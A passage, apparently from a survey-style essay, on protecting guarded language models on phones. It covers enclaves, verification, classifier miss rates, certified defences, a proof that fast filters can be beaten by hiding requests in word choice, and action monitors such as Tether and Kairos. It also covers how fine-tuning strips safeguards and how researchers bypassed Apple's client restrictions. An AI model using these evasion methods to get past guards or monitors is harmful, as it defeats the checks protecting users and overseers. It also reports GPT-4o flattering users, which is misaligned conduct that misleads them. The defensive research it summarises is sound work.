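In the vendor's defence, phones already have enclaves, and most owners seem content to let them handle payments and films. An enclave can also protect the owner, because malware that takes over Android can't read a conversation that stays inside the enclave. And an owner who dislikes the guarded model can delete it and install another.

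How much control the owner loses depends largely on which software the vendor insists on measuring. CCA's attestation report covers the realm and the firmware beneath it, but not Android, so a vendor could release its model to a phone whose owner has replaced Android. If the vendor also required an unmodified operating system, owners would have to choose between using the model and controlling the rest of their phone. The guard doesn't need that requirement, because the enclave already prevents the operating system from accessing the weights.

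A vendor could ease the privacy concern by publishing the enclave's code and keeping only the weights secret. Owners, or experts they trust, could then check that the code matches the attested hash and has no way to send prompts elsewhere. They still couldn't tell whether the guard would refuse a prompt without submitting it. Publishing the guard's weights as well would let them find out, but attackers could use the same weights to practise getting past the guard.

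## What can be verified about a guard

An enclave can show which program a phone is running, but somebody still has to establish that the program is correct, which is Anderson's third requirement. A guard has two parts, a classifier and the ordinary code that calls it. Researchers can prove a good deal about the code, which takes a lot of work but is getting easier. They can prove very little about the classifier, and making it smaller doesn't help much.

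### Proving the code around the classifier

A proof about a program shows that it obeys a written specification on every possible input. For the code around the classifier, the specification could be short:

- The model never runs on an input unless the classifier has approved that exact input.
- If the classifier crashes or returns something unexpected, the code refuses the prompt.
- Only a signed update can change the threshold.

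These rules concern the order of events and whether two pieces of data are the same, not harm, so a *proof assistant*, a program that checks every step of a proof, can handle them. A proof of the first rule would fail for the version of Chrome's Prompt API described earlier, because Chrome gave the model images that the request check never examined.

The older benchmark for this kind of work is seL4, a *microkernel* (a very small operating system core) that keeps programs apart. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group that developed it, seL4 has 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly. The group verified 7,500 of the C lines with a 200,000-line proof. Design, documentation, programming and proof together took about 25 person-years.

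That is roughly 300 verified lines per person-year. At the same rate, verifying the 1,000-line secure driver in TZ-LLM would take more than three person-years, and verifying its 17,000-line secure operating system would take almost sixty. These estimates are probably too high, since the 25 person-years included research and tools that later projects can reuse. The code around a guard's classifier might need only a few hundred lines, so a phone maker could feasibly verify it.

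The seL4 project now says it has proved that its finished binary, on ARM and RISC-V processors, does what its specification describes and nothing more, and that no program can change data without permission. The project warns that proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the proof takes for granted, including about 1,200 lines of startup code, correct cache management, and hardware that works as advertised. An owner who opens the phone and disturbs its power supply can make the hardware assumption false.

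Proofs can also cover the boundary between an enclave and the code outside it. Dongol (2026), in *Relativising Integrity and Robustness*, analysed C programs that keep some functions inside an enclave and others outside, including a token that issues one-time passwords. If the token keeps its counter in the phone's ordinary file system, an attacker can make it issue the same password twice. An enclave that counts refused prompts would have the same flaw if it kept the count there, and a failed attempt to prove the enclave secure could reveal the flaw before release.

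### Tether's verified policy engine

A current example comes from Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, who built a reference monitor for AI agents that run commands on a computer. Each command goes through four steps:

1. Tether runs the command on a disposable copy of the file system and holds any outgoing network request.
2. It records every call the command makes to the operating system.
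3. It translates those calls into eleven kinds of abstract action, such as reading, copying or uploading a file.
4. A policy engine checks the actions. If it allows them, Tether makes the changes permanent and releases the requests. If not, Tether discards both.

The engine keeps a label on every file. In one example, an agent uploads a harmless report to a website, copies a confidential inventory over the report, and then repeats the upload command. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second, because the copy gave the report the inventory's label.

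Sistla and colleagues wrote the engine in Lean, a programming language that is also a proof assistant. They proved general facts about it, for example that a refused action leaves the engine's records unchanged. They also proved seven guarantees about the 24-rule policy they used in their tests. One is that if an agent starts without secret data, nothing labelled secret ever reaches its model, however many actions the agent takes. Testing couldn't establish this, because the number of possible action sequences is unlimited. The researchers used a language model to help write the proofs, which is safe because Lean rejects a faulty proof whoever wrote it. Their use of a model suggests that verification may soon take much less work than it did for seL4.

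The proofs cover only the last of the four steps. If the translation misses some way of copying a file, the label doesn't follow the data, and the engine correctly applies its policy to false information. To look for such errors, the researchers generated many file-copying workflows at random and had an AI agent try to evade the monitor. They found gaps, including one involving *hard links*, which give a single file two names. After three rounds of work, the agent's success rate fell from 40 percent to zero. The operating system's kernel, the tracing software and the network proxy are also unproven parts of the trusted computing base.

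In tests on recorded agent runs, Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope and wrongly blocked 4.7 percent of 1,590 harmless runs. The researchers had refined the policy using runs from the same benchmarks, so Tether may do worse on new tasks. They also report that 22 percent of runs on one benchmark and 28 percent on the other required judging content, such as noticing sabotage in code the agent was allowed to edit. No formal monitor can handle those cases, and a prompt guard's classifier does nothing except judge content.

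### Why a small classifier is still hard to verify

LiteLMGuard's classifier has 15 million weights, which is tiny for a language model. But with a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens, there are about 3.5 × 10⁸⁹ possible prompts of just 20 tokens, so nobody can test them all. Ordinary programs can have as many possible inputs, but an instruction such as "if the classifier fails, refuse" divides them into two cases that an analyst can consider separately. A classifier's weights come from training, and an analyst usually can't tell what any one of them is for.

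The more basic obstacle is that there is no specification to prove the classifier against, and a faster computer would not change that. The seL4 proof shows that code matches a specification. A specification for a guard would have to define a forbidden prompt exactly, and nobody has such a definition. A parent might sensibly ask "How much paracetamol is dangerous?", but the same question would be worrying from somebody in despair. If someone did write a definition that a computer could apply, the vendor could use it as the guard instead of the classifier.

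In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) tried to get around this by using examples as the definition. A classifier turns a prompt into a long list of numbers, and its last layer combines them into a score between 0 and 1. They recorded the lists for 10,000 toxic texts, treated each list as a point, drew a box around the points, and asked whether the last layer would block every point in the box.

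They could answer this with a single calculation. Suppose each list has only two numbers, and the toxic examples range from 1 to 3 on the first and from 0 to 4 on the second. The last layer doubles the first number, subtracts the second, and converts the result to a score, and the classifier blocks anything above 0.5. The lowest score in the box is at the corner where the first number is 1 and the second is 4. The result there is −2, which converts to a score of 0.12, so the classifier would let that point through and the check fails.

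Kezins and colleagues trained three classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and all three failed every check with boxes. A failing corner of a box may not correspond to any text a person could write, and the researchers had no way to turn it back into words. But some of their original toxic examples scored between 0.002 and 0.07, so the classifiers did miss real toxic texts.

A pass would have been limited too, because the method checks only the last layer and only the kinds of harm in the examples. For Llama, the box contained just 23 percent of new toxic texts. A looser method estimated that the classifier would block 90 percent of the toxic region for GPT-2, 80 percent for Llama and 55 percent for BERT. Lowering BERT's threshold raised its figure to 100 percent, but the classifier then also blocked 59 of 100 harmless test texts.

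### What a clean test result is worth

If nobody can prove that a classifier is right, a vendor can still measure how often it is wrong. Suppose a guard has a miss rate of *p* and a tester gives it *n* harmful prompts, drawn at random. The chance that it catches them all is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the highest miss rate that a clean result fails to rule out at 95 percent confidence, which is close to 3/*n*:

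| Harmful prompts tested, none missed | Highest miss rate not ruled out | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.03% |

The Llama classifier missed none of 100 toxic texts in its ordinary test, which under the rule is consistent with up to about 300 misses in 10,000. Kezins and colleagues found some misses among their 10,000 examples.

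*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026) uses this calculation to criticise trusting an AI agent after ten approved actions, and its warnings also apply to guards. If the tests resemble each other, a vendor needs more of them. A low miss rate can still produce many failures, and a guard that misses 0.5 percent of harmful prompts has a 99.3 percent chance of missing at least one of a thousand such prompts. Each bound also has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, so a vendor that tested LiteLMGuard's 61 categories of harm separately might get about three wrong bounds.

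The same equation gives the chance that an owner who keeps rewording a request gets past the guard. With a 3 percent miss rate, the chance that at least one of 100 independent tries succeeds is about 95 percent, so a guard that missed none of 100 test prompts could still fail against someone who makes 100 attempts. Limiting that person's chance of success to 5 percent would require a miss rate of about 0.05 percent, and the vendor would need about 5,800 tests without a miss to show it.

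Even those 5,800 tests would only show how the guard handles prompts like the ones tested, not prompts designed to fool it. An attacker doesn't choose prompts at random, and a guard that misses only one random prompt in a million could still miss every prompt that ends with a certain odd string. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, makes this point about benchmarks of known attacks and cites research in which attackers who adapted to their target got past twelve recent defences. The RSAC researchers also tailored their attack to Apple's filters, and it worked in 76 of 100 tests.

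### Guarantees against small changes

*Certified defences* offer a mathematical guarantee about prompts an attacker chooses, but only if those prompts are close to one the guard has already judged. Many of these defences run the guard on altered copies of a prompt and take a vote among the verdicts.

In a simple scheme of this kind, the guard makes many copies of a 20-word prompt, each keeping five words picked at random. It judges each copy separately and goes with the majority. Suppose the verdict is "block" for 90 percent of a harmful prompt's copies. If an attacker changes one word, only a quarter of the copies contain it, so the verdict must still be "block" for at least 65 percent, and the guard has a certificate for one changed word. If the attacker changes two, about 45 percent of the copies contain at least one of them. The share judged "block" could then fall to 45 percent, which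 is less than a majority, so the certificate doesn't extend to two.

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) applies majority voting to a safety classifier derived from the language model. It separates the user's words from fixed parts such as system instructions, and guarantees the same verdict if an attacker changes up to a certain number of the user's tokens, however the attacker found those changes. In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) deal with changes that should preserve the meaning, such as synonyms. They criticise earlier methods for weak guarantees and for the computation needed to judge so many copies, and report improving on both.

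If LiteLMGuard's classifier took 135 milliseconds for each of 100 copies, one after another, a phone user would wait 13.5 seconds before the model started. Five random words from a prompt may also be too few to classify it correctly, so voting this way could make a guard less accurate on ordinary prompts.

A certificate guarantees that the guard's verdict is stable, but the verdict can still be wrong. If the guard wrongly passes a harmful prompt, it will also pass every variation the certificate covers. Changing one word can also make a harmless prompt harmful. If the guard's verdict on "How do I poison rats?" is certified for any one-word change, the guard must give the same verdict on "How do I poison guests?" If an attacker writes a new prompt instead of editing one the guard has blocked, existing certificates may not cover it. These methods are best suited to attacks that make a few small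 edits to a known prompt.

### Filters much weaker than the model

A guard on a phone has to be quick and small, so it can do much less computing than the model behind it. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, for some models no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. The proof applies to filters that let innocent prompts through, even if they learn from real data and query the model during training.

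Their attack hides a forbidden request in an innocent prompt's choice of words:

1. The attacker creates a *time-lock puzzle*, a calculation that takes a long, fixed time even for someone with many processors, and encrypts the forbidden request with the answer.
2. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like a string of random bits.
3. A language model writes an innocent prompt, using these bits whenever it would normally choose a word at random. If "dog" and "cat" are equally likely, for example, a 0 gives "dog" and a 1 gives "cat".
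4. The guarded model works out the bits from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it.

The filter could also recover the bits by solving the puzzle, but it doesn't have time. Without the solution, the bits look random to the filter, so it can't block the attacker's prompts without also blocking innocent ones.

Solving the puzzle means squaring a number many times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by another number each time. For example, starting from 2, squaring ten times and dividing by 77 gives the remainders 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can take a shortcut. They calculate (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, and the exponent 2¹⁰ leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, so the answer is 2⁴ = 16. With factors hundreds of digits long and a billion squarings, the attacker, who chose the factors, still gets the answer quickly,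 while the guarded model has to do all the squarings in order.

Ball and colleagues also proved related results under different assumptions:

| What the attacker has | Filters that fail | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|
| A puzzle the model can solve | Prompt filters much faster than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist |
| A secret key shared with the model | Any efficient prompt filter | One-way functions exist (easy to compute, hard to reverse) |
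| The model's public key | Any efficient prompt filter | Public-key encryption exists |
| A model that hides harm in its answers | Output filters, even ones slower than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist |

The result on output filters applies when it is hard to tell whether an answer is harmful. The paper's example is a long business plan that saves money by quietly steering a company away from certain clients.

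#### Do the assumptions still hold?

Cryptographers haven't proved these assumptions, and according to *Some background on the possibility of an impending cryptographic disaster* (benwr, 2026), basically no problem has been proved hard in the way cryptography needs. A quantum computer could break the time-lock puzzle above by finding the factors. Newer puzzles rely instead on *Learning With Errors*, a problem that cryptographers hope quantum computers can't solve.

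Recent AI results have weakened that hope. Ben-Sasson (2026) reports in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* that Anthropic found an algorithm that could in theory solve some of the puzzles designed to resist quantum computers. Zvi (2026) adds in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* that OpenAI and Anthropic have made further, unpublished advances, but does not think anyone has "cracked" current encryption. If an algorithm did solve Learning With Errors, the theorem could still rely on the older puzzle until someone could factor large numbers quickly.

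One version of the attack needs no computational assumption. If the attacker and the model share a secret random string as long as the message, the attacker can use it once to hide a prompt, and no amount of computing will reveal that prompt. Breaking the assumption behind other versions would only remove the proof that a perfect filter is impossible, without showing how to build one.

#### Ordinary misuse is not the worst case

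Ball and colleagues accept that the model in their proof is contrived, since somebody has to build it to look for hidden bits and obey them. An ordinary phone model would presumably treat the prompt as the innocent text it appears to be. The theorem shows that no fast filter can protect every possible model, but it doesn't show how well LiteLMGuard protects Gemma. Most people who misuse a chatbot probably ask in plain words or copy a jailbreak from the internet, and an imperfect guard can stop many of them.

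The researchers reply that seemingly artificial weaknesses have led to real attacks before. In 2016, someone stole more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain by exploiting a flaw that had seemed theoretical. The warning is reasonable, but one example doesn't tell us how often this happens. Their broader conclusion, that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, is convincing if "safe" means a guarantee for any model, but much weaker as a prediction about a particular guard and model.

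The theorem matters most when an attacker publishes doctored weights, because the attacker can build the contrived model on purpose. A separate guard such as LiteLMGuard can still catch plain requests, but if the model also responds to hidden messages, anyone who has the key can get past any guard.

A vendor can avoid the theorem's result by restricting what people may ask. The proof requires a large variety of innocent prompts, because the attacker hides the message in the choice among them. An app with twenty fixed questions gives an attacker only about four bits per question, far too little for an encrypted request. Such an app is close to Anderson's query system and lacks most of what people want from a chatbot.

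### Checking actions instead of prompts

When a model can use tools, a monitor can check the model's actions instead of the text it reads. Suppose an assistant reads a stranger's email and might then send a message. A guard has to interpret the email to decide whether it contains a malicious instruction. But a monitor can enforce the rule "send nothing after reading a stranger's email" just by tracking whether the assistant has read such an email and blocking anything it then tries to send.

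In a study of prompt injection, Dongol proved that a rule of this kind prevents any leak that the agent's original plan wouldn't have caused, if it permanently withdraws every tool an injected instruction could use. In one example, an agent looks up its user's account number and then summarises an email that tells it to fetch a web address containing the number. Fetching the address would reveal the number to the attacker, but the leak can't happen if the monitor withdraws the fetching tool as soon as the agent reads the email. The proof covers any wording of the email and any plan fixed before the agent reads untrusted text. It assumes that each injected instruction makes a single tool call and that the model's timing doesn't depend on the secrets.

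The rule makes some tasks impossible, because an agent can't reply to the email without its sending tool. Dongol points out that a monitor that refuses everything would also count as secure.

Three other monitors from 2026 make this trade in different ways:

| Monitor | What it checks | What the researchers measured | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kairos | Every file and network operation leaving a virtual machine | Attack success fell from 47.0% to 2.7% on one benchmark | Harm done by the agent's text alone |
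| ARM | Every tool call, using a record of where its data came from | Blocked all three attack scenarios tried | Malicious users |
| OATS, from "Scan the Skill" | Every command, sorted into one of 33 classes | Recognised 52% of disguised commands, averaged over eight techniques | Harm that never becomes an action |

#### Kairos

*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose et al., 2026) separates *confinement* from *authorization*. Confinement means that nothing the agent does takes effect outside its virtual machine until the monitor releases it. Kairos guarantees this even if the agent is completely hostile, provided that the virtual machine, the host computer and the monitor work correctly. Authorization means releasing only what the user would want. Kairos doesn't guarantee this, because people can rarely specify their intentions completely in advance.

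Kairos uses fixed rules to decide clear cases and holds other actions while the agent continues with a temporary copy. For example, if an agent adds a script to a software project on a stranger's advice, Kairos waits to see what the script does. If the script tries to send out a private key, that is good evidence against it. A language model makes the final decision on held actions. The agent completed 42.7 percent of harmless tasks with the fixed rules alone and 85.1 percent when the language model could approve held actions, so about half of the completed tasks depended on the model's judgment about meaning, which can be wrong.

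#### ARM

*Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) examines what an agent can infer from a refusal. If a monitor refuses to open a file with "permission denied", the refusal reveals that the file exists, and the agent can report this in an email. The email contains no data from the file, so a monitor that only tracks data does not flag it. The paper's Agentic Reference Monitor (ARM) records the refusal and treats the agent's next tool call as possibly influenced by it. Its rules are fixed and take less than a millisecond to apply. However, the evaluation covers only three scenarios, and ARM may treat a harmless action as suspect just because it follows a refusal.

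#### "Scan the Skill"

Taneja and Weber's monitor, OATS, checks the commands that an agent runs while following *skills*, instruction files that people share online. Taneja and Weber distinguish whether a skill is malicious from whether an action is permitted on a particular computer. They found 705 skills that all of a registry's scanners had rated clean but that contained instructions many organisations forbid, mostly to download a program and run it immediately. One publisher accounted for 506 of them. A small company might allow such a command and a bank might forbid it, without either having to decide whether the publisher is honest.

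The OATS paper measures its system against Anderson's three requirements and concedes that it falls short. The paper considers the requirement to check every access met, but also says that an agent might call a tool by a route the monitor doesn't cover, which seems to put that in doubt. OATS only partly resists tampering, because an agent that can run commands can edit the settings that install the monitor. It meets the third requirement, that a monitor be small enough to verify, only with a pattern matcher that an attacker can avoid. In tests that split one dangerous command into three steps (download a file, make it executable, run it), OATS recognised none of the three test cases, because no single step looks like running code from the internet. Tether is better placed to connect such steps because it observes effects and remembers earlier ones.

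#### Why actions are easier to specify

An operating system offers a limited number of ways to affect the world, and each can be described exactly by details such as the file, address or program involved. People can therefore write exact rules about these actions, and a monitor can apply the same rule whether the instruction came from a polite email, a poem or a string of nonsense. There are many more ways to express a harmful idea, and whether it is harmful may depend on who is asking. Writing good rules for actions is still hard, and "don't send confidential files" is exact only once somebody has labelled the files. An organisation can decide how to label them, but it can't decide in advance what every future sentence will mean.

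Sistla and colleagues compared Tether with Anthropic's Auto Mode, in which a language model reviews each command, on the same agent runs. Auto Mode caught 91.6 percent of the attacks that Tether caught and wrongly blocked about twice as many harmless runs. When the researchers gave Auto Mode Tether's rules in writing, it raised fewer false alarms than Tether but caught only 89.2 percent of the attacks.

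Phone apps could use these methods where the model has tools. The developer of an app that summarises email could stop the model from sending anything after it reads a message, and could prove that the code enforces this. That would protect the owner from a hostile email even if the prompt guard missed it. But if the owner asks a chat model for instructions to make a poison, the only output is text on the owner's screen. An action monitor has nothing to block, which leaves the decision to the classifier.

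## Defences that do not need the guard to survive

When an owner asks a chat model how to make a poison, only the classifier can stop the request, and the owner can remove the classifier. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) leaves input and output filters out of its review of safeguards for downloadable models because anyone with the weights can trivially disable them. A developer can still leave dangerous knowledge out of the model, train the model to resist tampering, keep its riskiest abilities on a server, or release a less capable model.

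### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model

A language model learns most of its facts during *pretraining*, the first and longest stage of training, from an enormous collection of text. If the developer removes the text about a dangerous topic before pretraining, an owner who bypasses the guard can get little information about that topic from the model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* with text about biology that could be relevant to weapons.

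They built a filter with two stages:

1. A program searches every document for terms on a blocklist, such as "pathogen". A language model had drawn up the list from 24,453 documents on risky biology. About 92 percent of the pretraining documents pass at this stage.
2. A classifier reads the rest and separates documents on the dangerous topics from ordinary biology.

Running the classifier took less than 1 percent of the computing used for training. For most of the training text, though, the researchers used only the blocklist and removed everything it flagged, which was 8.42 percent of the documents. They preferred losing some harmless biology text to missing something dangerous.

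They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering. To measure dangerous knowledge, they used WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on related but less hazardous facts. Always picking the longest answer gets 46 percent of these questions right, so they dropped questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also used a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version and matched the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

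#### Can an owner put the knowledge back?

*Fine-tuning* means training a finished model further on new examples, and each adjustment of the weights is a *step*. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on risky biology for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models substantially resisted relearning it, and held out more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge, but it quickly defeated *circuit breaking*, a competing method that trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text.

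Each attack took about 17 hours on two high-end graphics cards. If a card costs $3 an hour to rent, that comes to about $100, so the price of computing won't stop anyone. Good training text may be harder to get. The researchers used a ready-made collection whose creators had spent over $200,000 on the WMDP data and questions. An owner without expert help might never assemble anything similar, but a well-funded group could.

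The owner can also supply the missing facts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave the models a passage containing each answer. The filtered models did well with the passages. Adding circuit breaking stopped them from using the passage, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning followed by a prompt containing the passage. This may matter less than it seems, because someone who already has the right document needs the model less.

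Filtering training data works better on knowledge than on attitudes. O'Brien and colleagues found that models another group had trained without toxic text were not consistently harder to fine-tune into bad behaviour. They suspect that precise scientific facts come from a few documents, whereas a model needs no special knowledge to be abusive or to agree to a harmful request. Casper and colleagues add that filtering has also failed for some narrow scientific topics, and that one attempt on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss was ineffective.

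Also, only developers who pretrain their own models can use the method. An app developer who downloads Gemma has to accept whatever Gemma learned. A developer who does pretrain may not discover that the filter was badly designed until the end of a long, expensive training run.

#### Moonshot's cut to Kimi's hacking skills

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot tried something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Before releasing the weights, it removed material on cyberattacks from the training data. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), it also removed such material from the practice tasks used in *reinforcement learning*, a later stage that rewards the model for doing tasks well.

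| Model | Tasks solved on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but removed only about a sixth of its improvement over K3. Moonshot aimed only to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do, and it achieved that, since DeepSeek's model scores 85.7 percent. Someone who wants help with hacking can still use a model that solves four in five of the tasks.

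Hacking is probably harder to filter out than virology. Finding flaws takes the same skill whether the goal is to fix them or exploit them, and Moonshot wanted its model to keep its general programming skill. Casper and colleagues list this kind of overlap as an open question for data filtering. Moonshot's scores are for the model as released, so they don't show how much fine-tuning an attacker would need to restore the lost ability.

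A model like this, with nearly 3 trillion parameters, would take up about 1.5 terabytes even at 4 bits per weight, far too much for a phone. The developer of a small model could make the same cuts, and a small model would be less able to work out what it was never taught because it has less general skill.

### Safeguards trained to survive fine-tuning

Developers who can't start again from pretraining can try to make a finished model difficult to retrain. An early and influential method was TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. It begins with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, and then repeats these steps:

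1. Make a copy of the model and attack it by fine-tuning it on forbidden material.
2. Measure how far the attack succeeded.
3. Adjust the original model so that the same attack would succeed less.
4. Adjust it as well to preserve its ordinary abilities.

The training tries to make this total as small as possible:

total = *a* × success of the simulated attack + *b* × damage to ordinary abilities

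The developer chooses *a* and *b*. A large *a* gives more protection and a less useful model.

When the researchers tried to make the attacker's errors as large as possible, the model learned to spoil the first few steps of an attack, but the attacker recovered later. They had better results when they trained the attacked copy to be as uncertain as possible about the next word on forbidden topics. They tested the method against up to 26 attacks and reported that it withstood hundreds of steps of fine-tuning.

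Another method, RepNoise, pushes the model's activations on harmful text towards random noise. Its own paper, *Representation Noising* (2024), reports that the result depended heavily on the *random seed*, the number that fixes the chance choices made during training. At the same learning rate, the defence lasted three passes through the attacker's data with one seed but failed in the first pass with another.

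#### How long the protection lasts

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-examined such claims in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and found that small changes to the attack, such as a different seed or training program, could overturn the original conclusions about both TAR and RepNoise. They warned that evaluations can easily make safeguards look more durable than they are.

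In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an attacker keeps fine-tuning. They applied six defences to four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, then fine-tuned each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples for 3,375 steps, at three learning rates. A judge model scored how useful the answers to harmful requests were, from 0 to 1. In all 72 runs, the defended model was more harmful at the end than at the start, by 0.372 on average. With Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one at 0.528.

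They explain this by the order of events. The developer must choose a defence before release, usually by simulating a short attack or a limited change to the weights. The attacker then decides how long to train, and longer training takes the model beyond anything the developer simulated.

One defence, VAA, did work on one model, Zephyr-7B, which never scored above 0.069 for harmfulness. But the defended model was also less capable from the start, scoring 42.5 percent on a set of general tests, against 66.4 percent without the defence. VAA worked less well on the other models, and Zloczower and colleagues ran each combination only once, so the Zephyr-7B result may be partly due to chance.

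Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, searched more widely for successful attacks. They tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 models, five of which had special defences, and ran 40 versions of each attack on each model. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least nine-tenths of its score on a general exam. For each model, at least one attack raised its harmfulness above 0.74 on the same scale. TAR lowered the worst result for Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 0.12, but it also cut the model's exam score from about 45 percent to 18 percent before any attack. Most of that fall came from wrong answers, and some came from answers in the wrong format.

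The defences did better against a weak attack of at most 64 steps in which only 2 percent of the examples were harmful. After the researchers tuned a defence called Booster, the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B under this attack fell from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full attack, harmfulness still ended at 0.82 or higher with every defence they had tuned this way. Such training may therefore be useful against accidents, such as the loss of refusals during some kinds of quantization, although these experiments did not test quantization.

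Newer methods are at least more predictable. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compares RepNoise with BECON under a long attack, using three seeds. RepNoise's harmfulness scores were 16, 44 and 37 out of 100, and BECON's were between 24 and 28. A vendor could plan around BECON's results more easily, even though RepNoise had the best single score.

Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so these methods can only make the attacker's work harder. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* adds that this work gets easier if an AI model can do the engineering, much as AI has made reverse engineering easier.

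### Keeping the riskiest abilities on a server

Running the model on a server restores Anderson's assumption that the attacker can't reach the hardware. The model's weights and the guard stay in a locked building, where the operator can repair both at any time, and the phone's owner can only send prompts. Casper and colleagues give the example of GPT-4o, which OpenAI returned to an earlier version after an update in April 2025 made it flatter users and encourage self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than 3 million times a month.

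This requires the user to give up privacy and offline use, as with Chrome's optional server check. Someone offline on a plane can't use the model at all, and someone asking about an illness has to trust the operator with the question.

#### Private Cloud Compute

Apple built Private Cloud Compute to reduce the loss of privacy. It promises that the servers never store a user's data, that they use it only to answer the request, and that outsiders can verify both promises. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, describe how a request reaches the server:

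1. The phone identifies itself to Apple and receives a long-lived token, which proves that it may use the service. Apple signs the token without seeing the number inside it, rather like signing a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper, so it can't recognise the token later.
2. The phone exchanges this token for a batch of one-time tokens. It does so through a relay run by another company, which hides the phone's internet address from Apple.
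3. The phone checks the server's attestation, encrypts the prompt, and sends it through the relay with a one-time token.
4. The server checks the tokens, decrypts the prompt, answers it and deletes it.

The relay hides the phone's address from the server that reads the prompt, and the relay can't read the prompt itself. Attestation here works in the opposite direction from attestation of an enclave on the phone, because the owner's device checks the company's software. Apple also publishes the compiled server programs so that researchers can run and study them. But it hasn't released all the source code, and researchers can't rebuild the programs to confirm that they match the source.

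Dittmar and colleagues tested the system by altering tokens on their own devices. They could use a "one-time" token between two and five times. The server also accepted a one-time token together with a long-lived token from a different device, which it should reject according to Apple's documentation. Neither flaw exposes anyone's prompts. They also complain that the device decides whether to use the server without telling the user, and that no setting restricts it to local models. In their tests on a Mac, proofreading ran on the device but summarising an email used the server.

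#### What a guard loses when users are anonymous

A guard on such a server can read every prompt, since the server has to decrypt it. But if the privacy design works, the operator can't tell that ten refused prompts came from one person, or that three harmless-looking requests belong together. Apple includes the long-lived token in each encrypted request so that it can deal with abuse, but it doesn't use the token yet. The server doesn't check the token's signature, and Apple would have to turn that check on before it could rely on the token to identify abusers.

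Apple limits how much anyone can use the service. Dittmar and colleagues could make about 1,000 requests a day with one long-lived token, and could get six such tokens from one device before Apple stopped issuing them. Once, 400 requests in a row led Apple to suspend a token for a month or two. These limits would hardly slow someone practising on a guard, since even the 300 or so tries an owner would need against a guard with a 1 percent miss rate would fit into a single day.

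Apple lets only its own software send prompts to the server, and offers no general chat window. The researchers switched off their Mac's system protections and wrote a chat program that sent the server any prompt they liked. This bypassed a restriction that Apple enforced on the owner's machine, but it did not give them a copy of the weights. A vendor that follows Apple's example should therefore run the guard on the server too.

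Apple divides the work by difficulty and sends a request to the server when the local model can't handle it. A vendor concerned about misuse could also divide it by danger, and handle detailed chemistry on the server and calendar entries on the phone. The two divisions will often match, because the larger model could usually do more harm.

### A model that can do less

Another defence is to make whatever stays on the phone less worth stealing. Apple (2025) describes its 3-billion-parameter model as good at summarising, extracting names and dates, and rewriting text, and says it is "not designed to be a chatbot for general world knowledge". In English, human graders found it competitive with Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, which anyone can download for free. An owner who breaks Apple's guard therefore gains roughly what they could already get.

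Developers can also limit what an app lets the model do. With guided generation, Apple's option for structured output, an app that sorts receipts could restrict the model's answers to five categories. Each answer then carries at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits of information, and no prompt will get instructions for a poison out of the app. The protection disappears if the developer adds a free-text field for comments. Leaving out tools the app doesn't need similarly limits what a hostile email can make the model do.

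These restrictions are part of the app, so an owner can avoid them by copying the weights. They work against outside attackers and ordinary users. If the model lacks an ability, the copied weights lack it too, which limits what an owner can do even after removing every other protection.

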